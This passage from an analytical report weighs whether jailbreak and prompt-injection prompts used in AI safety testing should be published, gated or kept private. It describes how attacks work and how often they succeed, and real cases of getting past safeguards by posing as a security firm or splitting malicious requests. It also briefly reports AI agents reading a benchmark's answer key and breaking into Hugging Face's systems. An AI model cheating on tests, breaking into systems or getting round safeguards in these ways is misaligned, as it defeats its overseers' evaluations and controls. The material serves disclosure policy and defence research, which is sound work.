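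The samples are too small. Each model received only 24 plain requests for each kind of harm, so one response changes its unsafe rate by about four percentage points. A model that responded safely to all 24 could still have a true unsafe rate of up to 12%, by the formula used earlier for prompts that never succeed. Even the averages over all eight models depend on few failures. The 1.56% rate for plain requests about violent crime comes from three unsafe responses out of 192. Applying many attacks to the same 24 seeds adds much less information than the number of responses suggests, because versions of one request tend to succeed or fail together.

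MLCommons could calculate a margin of error for the small sample but not for the judge's mistakes, because the judge returns only "violating" or "non-violating", with no measure of confidence. If the judge tended to mistake one model's style for harmful content, testing that model on more prompts would make its score look more precise without correcting the error. A false result about child exploitation could seriously damage a provider.

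MLCommons plans a larger set of human labels and a new judge for version 1.1. Version 0.5's judge missed 17.1% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones. Its replacement caught slightly more unsafe responses but raised more false alarms, though the two judges may not have been tested on equally difficult responses.

### How contamination happens

Public prompts can get into a model's training data because developers train on huge amounts of web text, which may include a prompt file or a paper that quotes it. Developers may also train on the file deliberately to improve their safeguards. Removing exact copies from the training data does not fully solve the problem, because training on similar prompts can also inflate a score, as it did in the retraining experiment with Llama 3 8B.

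An AI agent can also cheat on a test it wasn't trained on if it finds the test online. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* describes how, in August 2026, the open-weight model Kimi downloaded a benchmark's public files and read the answer key instead of solving the task.

Keeping the prompts private prevents all of this at first, but testing a closed model requires sending them to the provider's servers, where the provider could store them. Maple and colleagues left closed models out of version 1.0 partly for this reason, and partly because some providers' terms may forbid such tests. They plan to include closed models later, which will require agreements about what providers can keep. Outsiders will have trouble checking that providers comply.

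### Practice prompts and official prompts

AILuminate reduces the need for secrecy by splitting its prompts into a public half for practice and a private half for the official test. MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists four versions of the test.

| Version | Prompts | Judge | Results publishable under MLCommons' name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, open licence | Open source | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000, MLCommons licence | Open source | No |
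| Online practice | 12,000, MLCommons licence | Private | No |
| Official | 12,000, confidential | Private | Yes |

Developers can study the practice prompts, train on them and measure their progress before taking the official test. Other researchers can read thousands of examples and judge whether the questions are reasonable. They still have to trust that MLCommons's official prompts are similar.

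The split can also help to reveal contamination, because a model that has memorised the practice prompts should do better on them than on the official ones. If each half has 12,000 prompts and a model responds unsafely to about 1% of them, a difference of more than about 0.25 percentage points between the halves would be unlikely to arise by chance, provided the halves are equally difficult and the same judge grades both. This comparison would miss a model that had trained on similar prompts and improved equally on both halves.

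MLCommons describes the demo version's prompts on its technical page as a 10% random sample of the official test, but when it released them it described them as part of the practice set. The second description is more plausible, since the first would mean that a tenth of the confidential prompts were public.

The jailbreak benchmark does not yet benefit fully from this split because its seeds come from the practice half. A developer may have trained a model to refuse those exact requests, which would make the model look safer on the plain requests than it is and could make its Resilience Gap look larger. Maple and colleagues plan to take the seeds for version 1.1 from the official half.

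### Replacing the prompts instead of hiding them

Researchers can also publish a test, then generate a new one when developers have had time to train on the first. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, automated most of this process. They took 200 harmful requests from a benchmark and ran existing attack programs on four small open-weight models to produce a large pool of jailbreaks. They then selected 500 prompts, favouring those that had worked on the most models. Researchers can repeat the process with new attacks and new models whenever they need a fresh set.

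Zhang and colleagues tested their selections on ten models that they had not used to build the set. Their most effective selection succeeded in 81.8% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for 500 prompts chosen at random from the same pool. But it was worse at telling models apart, separating 71.1% of the pairs of models with statistical confidence, compared with 86.7% for the random selection. A prompt that works on nearly every model is of little use for finding out which model is safer. A selection that spread the prompts evenly over the 200 requests did well on both measures, with 73.3% success and 84.4% of pairs separated.

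Other researchers can repeat the comparison exactly because every model gets the same public prompts. They can't do this when an attack program writes new prompts for each model, since small changes in the program's settings can alter the results. However, scores from successive versions of the prompt set are not directly comparable, because one version may be harder. Versions that share attack programs and requests may also be too similar, so a developer who trains on the first may get an inflated score on the second.

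Replacing the prompts does not prevent misuse. The process selects the prompts that work on the most models, which are the ones a success threshold would remove, so each new version would give attackers another 500 strong prompts. An organisation could avoid this by keeping each version private until it has been replaced and its prompts no longer work on models in use.

### Gated datasets, from the lightest to the strictest

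Researchers can limit who gets the full text of the prompts by requiring people to apply for access to the file. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI datasets, lets authors do this and choose what applicants must provide.

Under the lightest access controls, users provide little more than a name. To get the *RAD Database and Paper-Core Evaluation Data*, a set of adversarial prompts for building defences, users share their contact details and accept the conditions. The resulting record of who took a copy may deter some people. Applicants for *GuidedBench*, a set of 200 harmful test cases, also explain briefly how they plan to use it.

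Chu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakQR*, ask applicants for proof of identity before sharing their dataset of 400 jailbreak prompts and the models' responses. Applicants must also accept a data use agreement that forbids commercial use and unauthorised sharing. The form asks for an institutional email address and an ORCID, a free identifier for researchers. Applicants who lack one of these write "PLACEHOLDER" instead, but according to the dataset's description they must supply at least one, and anyone who is rejected cannot apply again. Anyone can register an ORCID in a few minutes, so it proves little unless Chu and colleagues check the applicant's record of work.

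The strictest of these access rules covers the 6,406 prompts that Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) released as the *BELLS Jailbreak Dataset* with CeSIA, an AI safety non-profit. They grant access only to identifiable people who can show that no other dataset would serve their purpose, and they decline answers written in half sentences or bullet points. The rule suits someone repeating an experiment that used these prompts, but it is less suitable for a researcher testing a new defence on as many datasets as possible, who could replace any one of them with another.

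Requiring a well-written reason for access mostly stops careless applicants, because any chat model can write a convincing one for an attacker. Checking identity is more useful, because an attacker who gives a real name risks being caught, and inventing a researcher with an employer and a publication record takes more effort than most people would spend on a jailbreak. But identity checks shut out some legitimate users, such as independent researchers with no institutional address.

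0DIN's public dataset of AI flaws has a single open licence, so 0DIN limits access by choosing which records to reveal in full rather than who can read them. In *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective*, Thal (2026) explains that most records contain only a summary, the type of flaw and the affected model. A small number that have passed 0DIN's review also contain the working prompts, the models' responses and patterns for detecting the attack. Readers can use the dataset to check only the flaws whose full records are public. 0DIN also uses the full records in a commercial product, which gives it a business reason to withhold some of them, although Thal expects the public share to grow.

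### Leaks

Granting access on request lets authors choose who gets a copy from them, but they then depend on each user's promise not to pass it on. As with a clearing house, the risk of a leak grows with every recipient, and the BELLS dataset had 165 downloads in a month. Authors can't get a leaked file back, but they can make leaks easier to trace by changing a few prompts in each copy.

Strict gates seem to limit the number of copies. JailbreakBench's ungated dataset had 30,200 downloads on the same site, but it is also older and much better known, so the gate accounts for only part of the difference.

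A private test leaks less easily than one shared on request because few people hold the prompts, but both methods depend on the security of the computers that store them. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The break-in is not known to have exposed any gated prompts. For stronger protection, the owner can invite researchers to submit their models or code and run the tests on the owner's machines, so that the prompts never leave them. Researchers would get their results without being able to copy the prompts, but they would find it harder to investigate an odd result.

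### Favouritism in access

Whoever holds private prompts can favor some companies over others when sharing them. A provider that sees a test in advance can prepare for it, and one that receives working attacks can fix its model before its competitors do. Gray Swan's arrangement for the Arena, which gives two government institutes all the data and each company only part of it, raises the same concern.

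MLCommons is open to this suspicion because the companies it tests also help run it. The paper on the jailbreak benchmark has authors from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, and two of the eight tested models are Google's. One of them, Gemma 4 31B, was among the three that did better under attack than on plain requests. The paper gives no sign that Google had an unfair advantage, but outsiders can't rule it out when the attacks are secret. The unnamed member that reviewed the attacks would also have an advantage if it develops models.

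MLCommons has answered such concerns mainly with rules that apply to everyone. When it launched AILuminate, it said that no tested model had advance knowledge of the prompts or access to the judge (AIwire, 2024). It also adopted a policy of offering developers a practice test and notice before including their systems. For the jailbreak benchmark, developers got 14 days' notice, and Maple and colleagues picked the models by a fixed procedure rather than individually.

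Maple and colleagues also disclosed a mistake that could have put Alibaba at a disadvantage. They had used one of its small Qwen models both to generate prompts for one attack and to choose the attacks' settings, and then tested the same model. The attacks may therefore have worked unusually well against it. They calculated that removing the attack it had helped to write would not change its grade. They deserve credit for reporting this, but readers depended on them to do so, because nobody outside could have noticed the overlap without knowing which attacks they used.

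### The cost to reproducibility

Other researchers can't repeat or extend a test when its prompts are private. The Resilience Gap for text models was 19.8 points in version 0.5 and 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn that this does not show that models have become safer, because the models, seeds, attacks and judge all changed. With the prompts from both versions, another team could run the old attacks on the new models and find out how much each change contributed. Only MLCommons or a reviewer it has approved can do that now.

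MLCommons keeps the complete records and holds that somebody independent can check the evidence without making it public. Maple and colleagues mention secure archives, confidential appendices and timestamped submissions as ways to settle disputes and preserve researchers' credit. They also write that verification should not depend on developers vouching for themselves. By that standard, a review of the attacks by a member organisation is only a start. An auditor with no stake in the results could rerun a random sample of the prompts, have new people label the responses and publish how far the figures differ. Readers would then have a reason to trust the scores without seeing the prompts.

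Some organisations mix public and private material. On 1 December 2026, a company that compares AI models launched a safety index. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the index as combining four public evaluations with one that the company developed to test refusals under adversarial techniques. Outsiders can examine the public evaluations, and an unexpected gap between a model's public and in-house scores would give them something specific to ask about. But developers can train on the public evaluations, so a good overall score may partly reflect contamination.

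Other researchers can check the results of a private test later if the organisation retires it and publishes the prompts that have stopped working. By then, customers and regulators may already have relied on those results.

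## The argument for publishing successful prompts in full

Private tests and gated files leave most researchers unable to check a result. Some researchers therefore reject these restrictions and publish every prompt they have, including the ones that work. To judge their case, it helps to spell out what the other side has to believe. The argument for restricting a release has three premises:

1. Published prompts give attackers help that they would otherwise lack.
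2. Withholding a prompt does more than wait for somebody else to find it.
3. Defenders lose less from secrecy than attackers do.

If the first premise is false, there is nothing to protect; if the second is false, the protection is too brief to matter; and if the third is false, secrecy does more harm than good. Each premise is true for some prompts and false for others.

### The work that a published prompt saves

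*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public archive of jailbreaks. To enter an attack, researchers upload its prompts, which anyone can download along with the models' responses, the judge's verdicts and the success rates. Chao and colleagues shared their prompts and results with leading AI companies before going public. They argue that the archive adds little danger because the code for most attacks is already public, so attackers can generate such prompts themselves, and because a search engine can find most of the information that a jailbreak extracts.

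The first reason doesn't account for the work that people can skip by downloading finished prompts. By the researchers' own figures, the most effective attack on GPT-4 succeeded on 78% of the harmful requests but needed about 1,000 queries on average, not counting those used to design its template.

The second reason applies more to the models' answers than to the prompts. JailbreakBench covers only 100 harmful requests, but an attacker can often replace the request in a prompt and keep the surrounding text. The reason is also weaker now, because newer models such as Claude Fable 5 can find software flaws themselves, so the answers a jailbreak produces may not already be on the web.

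*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) measured how much work a successful prompt injection takes. In a public contest, 839 participants wrote emails to a simulated AI assistant, trying to make it send a message that its user had not asked for. Teams that got past a text classifier made 89 submissions on average before their first success. Against a chat model that screened the emails, the average was 506, though teams varied enormously. In one task, only 17% of the teams that tried managed to extract a confidential figure from an assistant running on GPT-4o mini with all the defences combined. A published solution would have spared the successful teams many attempts and given the others a prompt they could not produce themselves.

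Who gains from a release therefore depends on skill. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. Applying a scientific paper can take years of training, but using a jailbreak takes almost none, so the zone includes nearly everyone who can't write their own. The first premise is strongest for prompts that work on well-defended models, and weak for prompts that work on models almost anyone can jailbreak.

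### Two contests that published every attempt

Abdelnabi and colleagues published everything the participants submitted. The file has 370,724 entries from the first phase and 90,916 from the second, with 208,095 distinct prompts in total. Its MIT licence lets people use the data for almost any purpose. Labels show which emails triggered the unauthorised message and which also got past the defences, so a reader can quickly find the roughly 3,000 that did both. But the organisers kept one defence secret, a commercial text classifier belonging to Microsoft.

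They admit that the data could help people develop stronger attacks on real products. They consider this risk limited because the contest focused narrowly on indirect prompt injection in a simulated email program, and they believe the benefits to security research outweigh it.

The organisers of an earlier contest made the same judgement. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, asked teams to hide a six-character secret in a chatbot's instructions and then to extract the secrets other teams had hidden. Attackers broke all 44 defences at least once. The organisers published all 137,063 chats, again under the MIT licence, along with the defences. They acknowledge that attackers could use the data to build stronger attacks or to train models that break deployed defences automatically, but call the risks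 "very limited" because of the narrow focus.

That seems a fair assessment of the SaTML data. Only 5,461 of the chats (4%) extracted a secret, and these began with just 1,548 different first messages. Many of the attacks fit only six-character strings, and the chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which were already ageing. This narrowness also makes the data less useful to defenders, and Debenedetti and colleagues caution that it may not represent the tasks developers care about. A file with little value to either side is safe to publish, but that doesn't show whether it is safe to publish files that defenders badly want.

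The LLMail-Inject organisers tested attacks from the collection on models and tasks that had not been in the contest, and the results weaken the defence that the collection is narrowly focused.

| Task | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original email task | GPT-4o | 58% |
| Original email task | GPT-5 mini | 47% |
| Original email task | Meta SecAlign 70B, trained to resist prompt injection | 32% |
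| Original email task | GPT-5 with high reasoning | 23% |
| Coding assistant with an email tool | GPT-4o | 37% |
| Deleting calendar entries, with reworded attacks | GPT-4o | 45% |
| Uploading a file to an attacker, with reworded attacks | GPT-4o | 28% |

Nobody had tuned the attacks to these models. For the calendar and file tasks, a language model rewrote each attack to suit the new goal, which an attacker could do just as easily. A contest with a narrow task can therefore still produce prompts that work elsewhere. Before using narrow scope as a reason to publish, organisers should test whether their prompts work on other tasks and models, and take the result into account.

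The table does overstate the danger to a well-protected product. The tests counted any unauthorised use of a tool as a success, whether or not the attack would have got past a separate filter. When the organisers ran the chat-model screener on the contest attacks that had triggered the email tool, it caught 99.4% of those from the first phase and 96.5% from the second. It also flagged 5% of ordinary emails from a real company's archive, so some firms would find it too intrusive to use.

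The organisers could have withheld the roughly 3,000 prompts that beat both the model and its defences, and still published more than 200,000 others. But they recommend those 3,000 for stress-testing new defences, so withholding them would have removed the most useful part of the dataset.

### What one more file changes

People who favour full release often point out that many jailbreaks are already online. JailbreakDB, which Hong and colleagues assembled from 48 sources, has 445,752 entries, so publishing a few hundred more may seem to make little difference.

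The size of a collection is a poor measure of its use to an attacker, who needs to find a prompt that works. Hong and colleagues did not test the collection as a whole, so an attacker has no success rates to guide the search.

Suppose that one in 1,000 JailbreakDB entries works on some current model. The collection then holds about 446 working prompts, and an attacker picking entries at random would need about 1,000 tries to find one. If a researcher publishes 210 new prompts, half of which work, the public supply of working prompts rises by only 24%, but an attacker who starts with the new file needs about two tries. If the researcher removes the strong prompts first and the rest work no better than those in JailbreakDB, the attacker gains practically nothing.

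The existence of JailbreakDB is therefore a good reason to publish the weak prompts in a collection, but not the strong ones. This conclusion relies on the invented figure that one entry in 1,000 works. If one in five worked, an attacker would need five tries without the new file and two with it, and withholding the file would hardly be worth the trouble. The case for withholding strong prompts thus depends heavily on whether old prompts still work.

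### Whether old prompts are obsolete and new ones scarce

Defenders of secrecy reply that most public prompts are obsolete and that new effective ones are hard to find. Some evidence supports the first claim. Chao and colleagues tested the most popular template from Jailbreak Chat, a website where users shared jailbreaks. It worked on 90% of requests to Vicuna, an early open-weight model, but on none to Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The researchers think OpenAI probably patched its models because the template was so popular. If so, publicity helped make the prompt ineffective, which favours openness. But the template also failed on Llama 2, which OpenAI did not make, so ordinary safety training may explain the result.

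Old attacks fail less consistently on other models. Most of the published methods that Hong and colleagues ran on GPT-5.2 had success rates near zero, but a program that revises its prompts after each failure reached 41.8%. A method published in 2024 succeeded on 68% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and 94% of those to GPT-4.1, both released in 2025. The emails from LLMail-Inject also worked on models released after the contest. The average old prompt is probably useless against the best-defended models, but a few can remain effective for a year or more. These tests do not cover the leading models of late 2026.

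Nobody seems to have measured how scarce new effective prompts are. The closest evidence is another experiment by Abdelnabi and colleagues, who had GPT-5.4 list the strategies behind successful attacks from the contest's second phase. GPT-5.4 then wrote 500 new prompts from the list, without revising any that failed. Ninety of them (18%) worked on GPT-5.4 mini and ten (2%) on GPT-5.2. New effective prompts are hardly scarce if, even at the 2% rate, somebody with a script needs only about 50 attempts per success.

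But the experiment started from a large collection of successful attacks, which outsiders have only because the organisers published it. New prompts may be easy to make partly because old ones are public. To test this, someone would have to compare GPT-5.4's output with and without the collection.

The scarcity of effective prompts also depends on the target. Attackers would have trouble replacing the 44 attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark that beat Claude Opus 4.5, but they would need no more than an hour to replace a prompt that works only on an easy target.

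### Waiting for somebody else

The usual objection to the second premise is that somebody else will publish the prompt anyway. The earlier calculation of rediscovery shows that withholding a prompt can still shorten the time attackers have to use it, as long as the provider fixes the problem or retires the model in the meantime.

Shevlane and Dafoe go further and argue that researchers should ignore the possibility that others will publish the same result. They suggest asking instead "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Suppose ten groups have found the same prompt and each has a 20% chance of publishing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, and any single group's restraint would make little difference. But if a shared norm cut each group's chance to 2%, the overall chance would fall to about 18%.

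This is a good rule for prompts that are still secret. Shevlane and Dafoe also want researchers to disregard what earlier publications have revealed, which seems too strict for prompts. Once an exact prompt is on a public forum, withholding another copy protects nobody and still hinders researchers. The rule also doesn't stop attackers from discovering the prompt themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe account for this possibility and add that it is more serious when attackers share their discoveries.

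The second premise is weakest for open-weight models, because a prompt that works on downloaded copies will still work on them after the researcher delays publication. Unless users move to a newer model, withholding the prompt helps only until someone else finds it.

### What defenders lose

Chao and colleagues complain that many jailbreak results can't be reproduced because the researchers withhold their prompts, keep their code closed or test on commercial models that keep changing. A public archive of prompts solves the first problem and preserves prompts that would otherwise vanish when sites like Jailbreak Chat go offline. Still, the same prompts may give a different result if a commercial model like GPT-4 has changed since the original test.

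An archive also lets researchers compare defences on the same attacks. Chao and colleagues reran the attack that had succeeded on 78% of requests to GPT-4, and it still succeeded on 56% with one defence in place and on 10% with another. Such a test can reveal a weak defence, but they warn that it sets only a lower limit on the danger, since an attacker who knows about a defence can write new prompts to get around it.

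LLMail-Inject shows most clearly what defenders gain from strong prompts. Meta SecAlign had allowed fewer than 5% of attacks on earlier benchmarks, which mostly reuse a few templates, but it allowed 32% of the contest attacks. GPT-5 had allowed at most 0.2% of attacks on earlier tests of AI agents, but it allowed 23% of the contest attacks. Developers who had only the weaker attacks could have believed they had almost solved the problem.

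The organisers also used the first phase's attacks to build a blocklist that rejected those attacks and close paraphrases in the second phase. In that phase, no attack on GPT-4o mini succeeded against all the defences combined. The organisers cite this as evidence that the data has defensive value, but they had also improved several other defences, so the result doesn't show how much the blocklist contributed. They built the blocklist from attacks they had collected themselves, so it shows the value to defenders of having the attacks, which doesn't require making them public.

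Lent and colleagues argue more generally that secrecy hurts defenders more than attackers. They write that malicious hackers "will always make time" to rebuild an attack from a paper, while defenders are short of time and struggle without clear resources. In their view, withholding code therefore gives attackers a head start. Of the 80 papers they reviewed, 36% came without usable code.

This argument rests on experience, without measurements of how long either side takes. It also applies more to code, which a patient reader can often rebuild from a paper, than to the exact text of a prompt. The Jailbreak Foundry experiment suggests that missing code now hinders busy defenders less than it did when those papers came out.

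The shortage of time can also count against publication. If defenders are slow to act, a working prompt helps attackers on the first day and defenders some weeks later. Lent and colleagues, who cite the Rapid7 finding on how fast attackers move, want researchers to notify the affected parties first and to release code only when appropriate. If the code is too dangerous to release, they suggest reconsidering whether to publish the paper at all.

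Some defenders do not need a public file, because researchers can send them prompts directly. For a jailbreak of a commercial model, the most important defender is the provider, and a private report gives it the full text without giving attackers anything. In that case, the third premise is fairly secure. But private reporting leaves out academics, small companies and volunteer developers whom nobody thinks to notify. These groups matter more for prompt injections, which can affect thousands of products, so the premise is much less certain for those attacks.

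### When publication helps defence more than offence

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after a dispute about GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. Both sides had borrowed their arguments from software security. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether the conditions that justify publishing software flaws also hold for AI research.

On the attackers' side, they ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. On the defenders' side, they ask the same two questions and three more: how many more people will work on a solution after publication, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to deploy everywhere.

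On these questions, the case for disclosure is strong for software flaws, because a vendor can often write a complete fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. The case is weak for mechanical locks. In 2003, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. The case is weaker still for nuclear engineering, since the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium does not help anyone build a better bunker.

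Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. Adversarial prompts instead exploit a model that somebody built and may be able to change. Whether publishing a prompt makes misuse worse depends on the model it targets.

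| Question | Jailbreak of a commercial model | Jailbreak of an open-weight model | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers manage without the published prompt? | Less often if the model is well defended | Usually, since they can retrain their own copy | Less often if the product is well defended |
| Can they use it as it stands? | Usually | Usually | Often only after adapting it to the target |
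| Does a solution exist? | The provider can block the technique but not remove the weakness | Not for copies that attackers control | Filters and limits on what the agent may do |
| Who has to put it into use? | One provider | Nobody can do so for every copy | Every company with an affected product |

For a commercial model, publishing the prompt before the provider has fixed the problem adds danger and little protection, since the provider could work from a private report instead. After the fix, publication is much less dangerous and lets others check the provider's account.

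Publishing a jailbreak of an open-weight model does little for either side.

The decision to publish is hardest for prompt injections. Publication can reach companies that no researcher would have known to contact, and the results for Meta SecAlign show that strong public attacks can reveal misplaced confidence in a defense. But attackers will also read the published prompts, and every company that has not yet added a filter will be vulnerable.

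Shevlane and Dafoe suggest making a release favour defenders by preparing protective tools and publishing them with the research. Abdelnabi and colleagues did much of this, releasing four of their defences and the contest software along with the attacks. But attackers can still use such a release more easily, because they can copy a prompt from the file in seconds, whereas a company has to install a defence, adjust it to its own email and put up with the false alarms.

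Shevlane and Dafoe count only the effects on security, leaving out the other benefits of open science, such as faster progress and better scrutiny of what laboratories do. They acknowledge that these benefits can sometimes justify a release that makes misuse somewhat easier, so a researcher can accept all three premises for a particular prompt and still have a reason to publish it.

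## Evidence on whether these measures reduce misuse

The best evidence on filtering, rewording or delaying prompts would compare real misuse with and without the measure. Lakera, Gray Swan and MLCommons have each limited a release, but they measured how often prompts succeed in tests, not how the limits affected real misuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue for short embargoes but do not measure their effect on misuse. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from providers' reports on people they caught misusing their models, data on how jailbreaks spread, and studies of what attackers did after software flaws were disclosed.

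### From a working prompt to a harmful act

A published prompt does harm only if a malicious person finds it, tries it on a model where it still works, gets a usable answer and acts on it. Laboratory tests measure only whether the prompt works. A change that lowers a prompt's success rate in the laboratory, as paraphrasing sometimes does, may therefore barely reduce the number of harmful acts.

Suppose rewording cuts a jailbreak's success rate from 40% to 20% per try, and 100 malicious people use it. If each gives up after one failure, the number who succeed drops from 40 to 20. If each makes up to ten independent tries, the number drops only from about 99 to 89, and some of the 11 who fail will turn to another jailbreak or an open-weight model. The amount of misuse prevented depends on how persistent these people are and what alternatives they can find, which testing the prompt on a model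 doesn't measure.

Some misuse needs no jailbreak. ASIS, an association of security professionals, cites tests by the group Tech Against Terrorism in which models refused only 57% of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases. Withholding adversarial prompts can prevent, at most, misuse that relies on a published prompt, so it doesn't stop people who get help by asking plainly.

### Public jailbreak prompts in providers' threat reports

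The most direct observation of attackers copying public jailbreaks is nearly two years old. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) covers government-backed hackers and propagandists who used its Gemini chatbot. Google saw "a handful of cases" in which they pasted in publicly available jailbreak prompts with small changes to the final instruction. None of these attempts got past Gemini's safety controls. One group used a public jailbreak to request a tool for knocking websites offline, then abandoned the session when Gemini refused. Other attackers rephrased a request or sent it again, also without success. Google saw nobody engineering prompts of their own.

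Both sides of the publication debate can use this finding. The public prompts did not help these attackers, which suggests that publishing them did little harm. But the attackers looked for public prompts, and a newer or stronger one might have worked. Google did not report how old the prompts were or whether any came from researchers.

Google also studied only government-backed groups, which usually have skilled staff, and not the less skilled people who gain most from a ready-made prompt.

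Later reports describe attackers who did not need a published prompt. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes Russian-speaking malware developers who collected pieces of code that were harmless on their own after its models refused their openly malicious requests. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reports that hackers the company linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a few. They got past Claude's safeguards partly by pretending to work for a legitimate security firm.

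The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes state-linked hackers using the same kind of false identity when they tried to get help finding software flaws. One group sent thousands of repetitive prompts, and others used software that pools many accounts, which protects them against bans. Google wrote that attackers had not yet made a breakthrough in bypassing the core security of leading models. It did not report how often anyone used a public jailbreak.

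These attackers could write a false identity in a sentence or two, so withholding research prompts would not have stopped them. The reports suggest that skilled groups do not need published collections of prompts.

Counting the people who paste in a prompt can understate its importance, because one working prompt may serve many users. Google found that PROMPTSPY, an Android malware program, contains a built-in prompt meant to get past a model's safety filters, which its developer had to find only once. In February 2026, Google reported that underground services such as Xanthorox rely on jailbroken commercial models. Customers of these services may never see a jailbreak, but a strong published prompt could help the operators.

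All these reports cover only misuse that a company noticed and chose to describe, and providers have a reason to publicise refusals. They also date quickly. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", so the findings from May might no longer hold.

### The reported jailbreak training in Boko Haram

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support their case for better disclosure with a report that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak AI models. The claim comes from a study by Antonia Juelich, which the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published on 10 July 2026. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria.

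The interviewees described foreign trainers, some linked to Islamic State, who came to the group's camps between 2023 and 2025. The trainers brought laptops and showed selected commanders how to prompt and jailbreak chatbots. Between 30 and 50 leaders and fighters reportedly attended one session. When a chatbot refused a request, trained users worked around the refusal, asked the trainers for help or switched accounts. The interviewees named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among their tools, and said AI had helped them build more powerful explosives and plan attacks.

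This is fairly good evidence that the training took place, because former members of both of Boko Haram's rival factions described being trained, through different contacts. It is weaker on the details because it consists of people's memories, not chat records. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) attributes the most vivid account of a training session to a single former commander, who dated the session to 2023 or 2024.

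Press accounts also differ on how recent the evidence is. Chow reports AI use as late as mid-2025, while ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024. If both are right, the interviewees heard about the 2025 use from others.

In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic described their safeguards in general terms but did not confirm or dispute the accounts.

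The study also provides limited evidence about harm. Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, and does not claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. HSToday adds that some of the group's questions were general ones that a chatbot might answer without a jailbreak, and that the study did not assess the latest safeguards.

The press accounts do not include the source of the trainers' methods, which could have been research papers, internet forums or the trainers' own experiments. The trainers taught the methods in person and gave help afterwards, so removing prompts from public files would not have interrupted the teaching. It could have helped only if the trainers had originally learned from such files. Juelich's findings are a good reason for providers to fix jailbreaks quickly, but they do not show that publishing prompts contributed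 to the group's attacks.

### How jailbreaks spread and how long they last

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on sites such as Reddit and Discord between December 2022 and December 2023. It sorted them into 131 groups of prompts with similar text, which it calls "communities". Twenty-eight accounts kept improving their jailbreaks for more than 100 days. Five prompts succeeded in 95% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days.

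Those five prompts show that publicity alone does not ensure a fix. OpenAI may have blocked the most popular template on Jailbreak Chat, as Chao and colleagues suspected, but other public prompts kept working for months. But that was in 2023, and providers have since added separate filters that they can update without retraining the model.

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how jailbreaks changed during 2023. They could not get providers' logs, so they used votes on Jailbreak Chat to estimate which prompts were in use. Archived copies of the site gave them 76 reusable jailbreaks with their votes over ten months. For each day, they drew ten prompts at random. Half the draws favoured prompts with the most votes, to imitate newcomers who pick something well known, and half favoured prompts whose votes were rising fastest, to imitate people who follow trends.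 This produced 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in their dataset, and nearly all the others came from Shen and colleagues' collection.

They then trained a detector on the first month's jailbreaks and ran it on the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Jailbreaks changed slowly enough that retraining the detector every week on its own classifications kept it accurate. The retrained version missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period when set to wrongly flag one harmless prompt in 1,000.

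If new jailbreaks mostly resemble old ones, a provider that has seen this month's prompts can block most of next month's. Private reports are then more valuable, and withholding one more prompt of a familiar type conceals little. But these results depend heavily on the votes, and a prompt can keep its votes after it has stopped working, which would make the mix of jailbreaks look more stable than it was. The test also measured whether a detector recognised the prompts, and an old prompt that it recognises may no longer work on any model.

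The detector did much worse on unfamiliar methods. Piet and colleagues tested it on attacks from two published automated methods that were not in its training data. Of the attacks that drew a harmful answer, it caught 10% from one method and 14% from the other. A new method could therefore get past filters built from forum prompts, so its discoverer has a strong reason to send examples to providers before publishing.

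These data do not show what share of circulating prompts began in research releases. Piet and colleagues left out machine-optimised attacks like those two because they considered them less common, costly to use and dependent on expertise. Someone with dated copies of forum posts and research datasets could estimate the share by matching the texts and checking which appeared first. A low share would weaken the case for restricting research releases, since most attackers would be getting their prompts elsewhere.

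Anyone attempting this would first have to clean the data. Piet and colleagues checked 2,674 forum prompts labelled as jailbreaks and found that only about 35% were general-purpose, meaning someone could reuse them with a different harmful request. Many of the others were role-play stories written to get explicit content.

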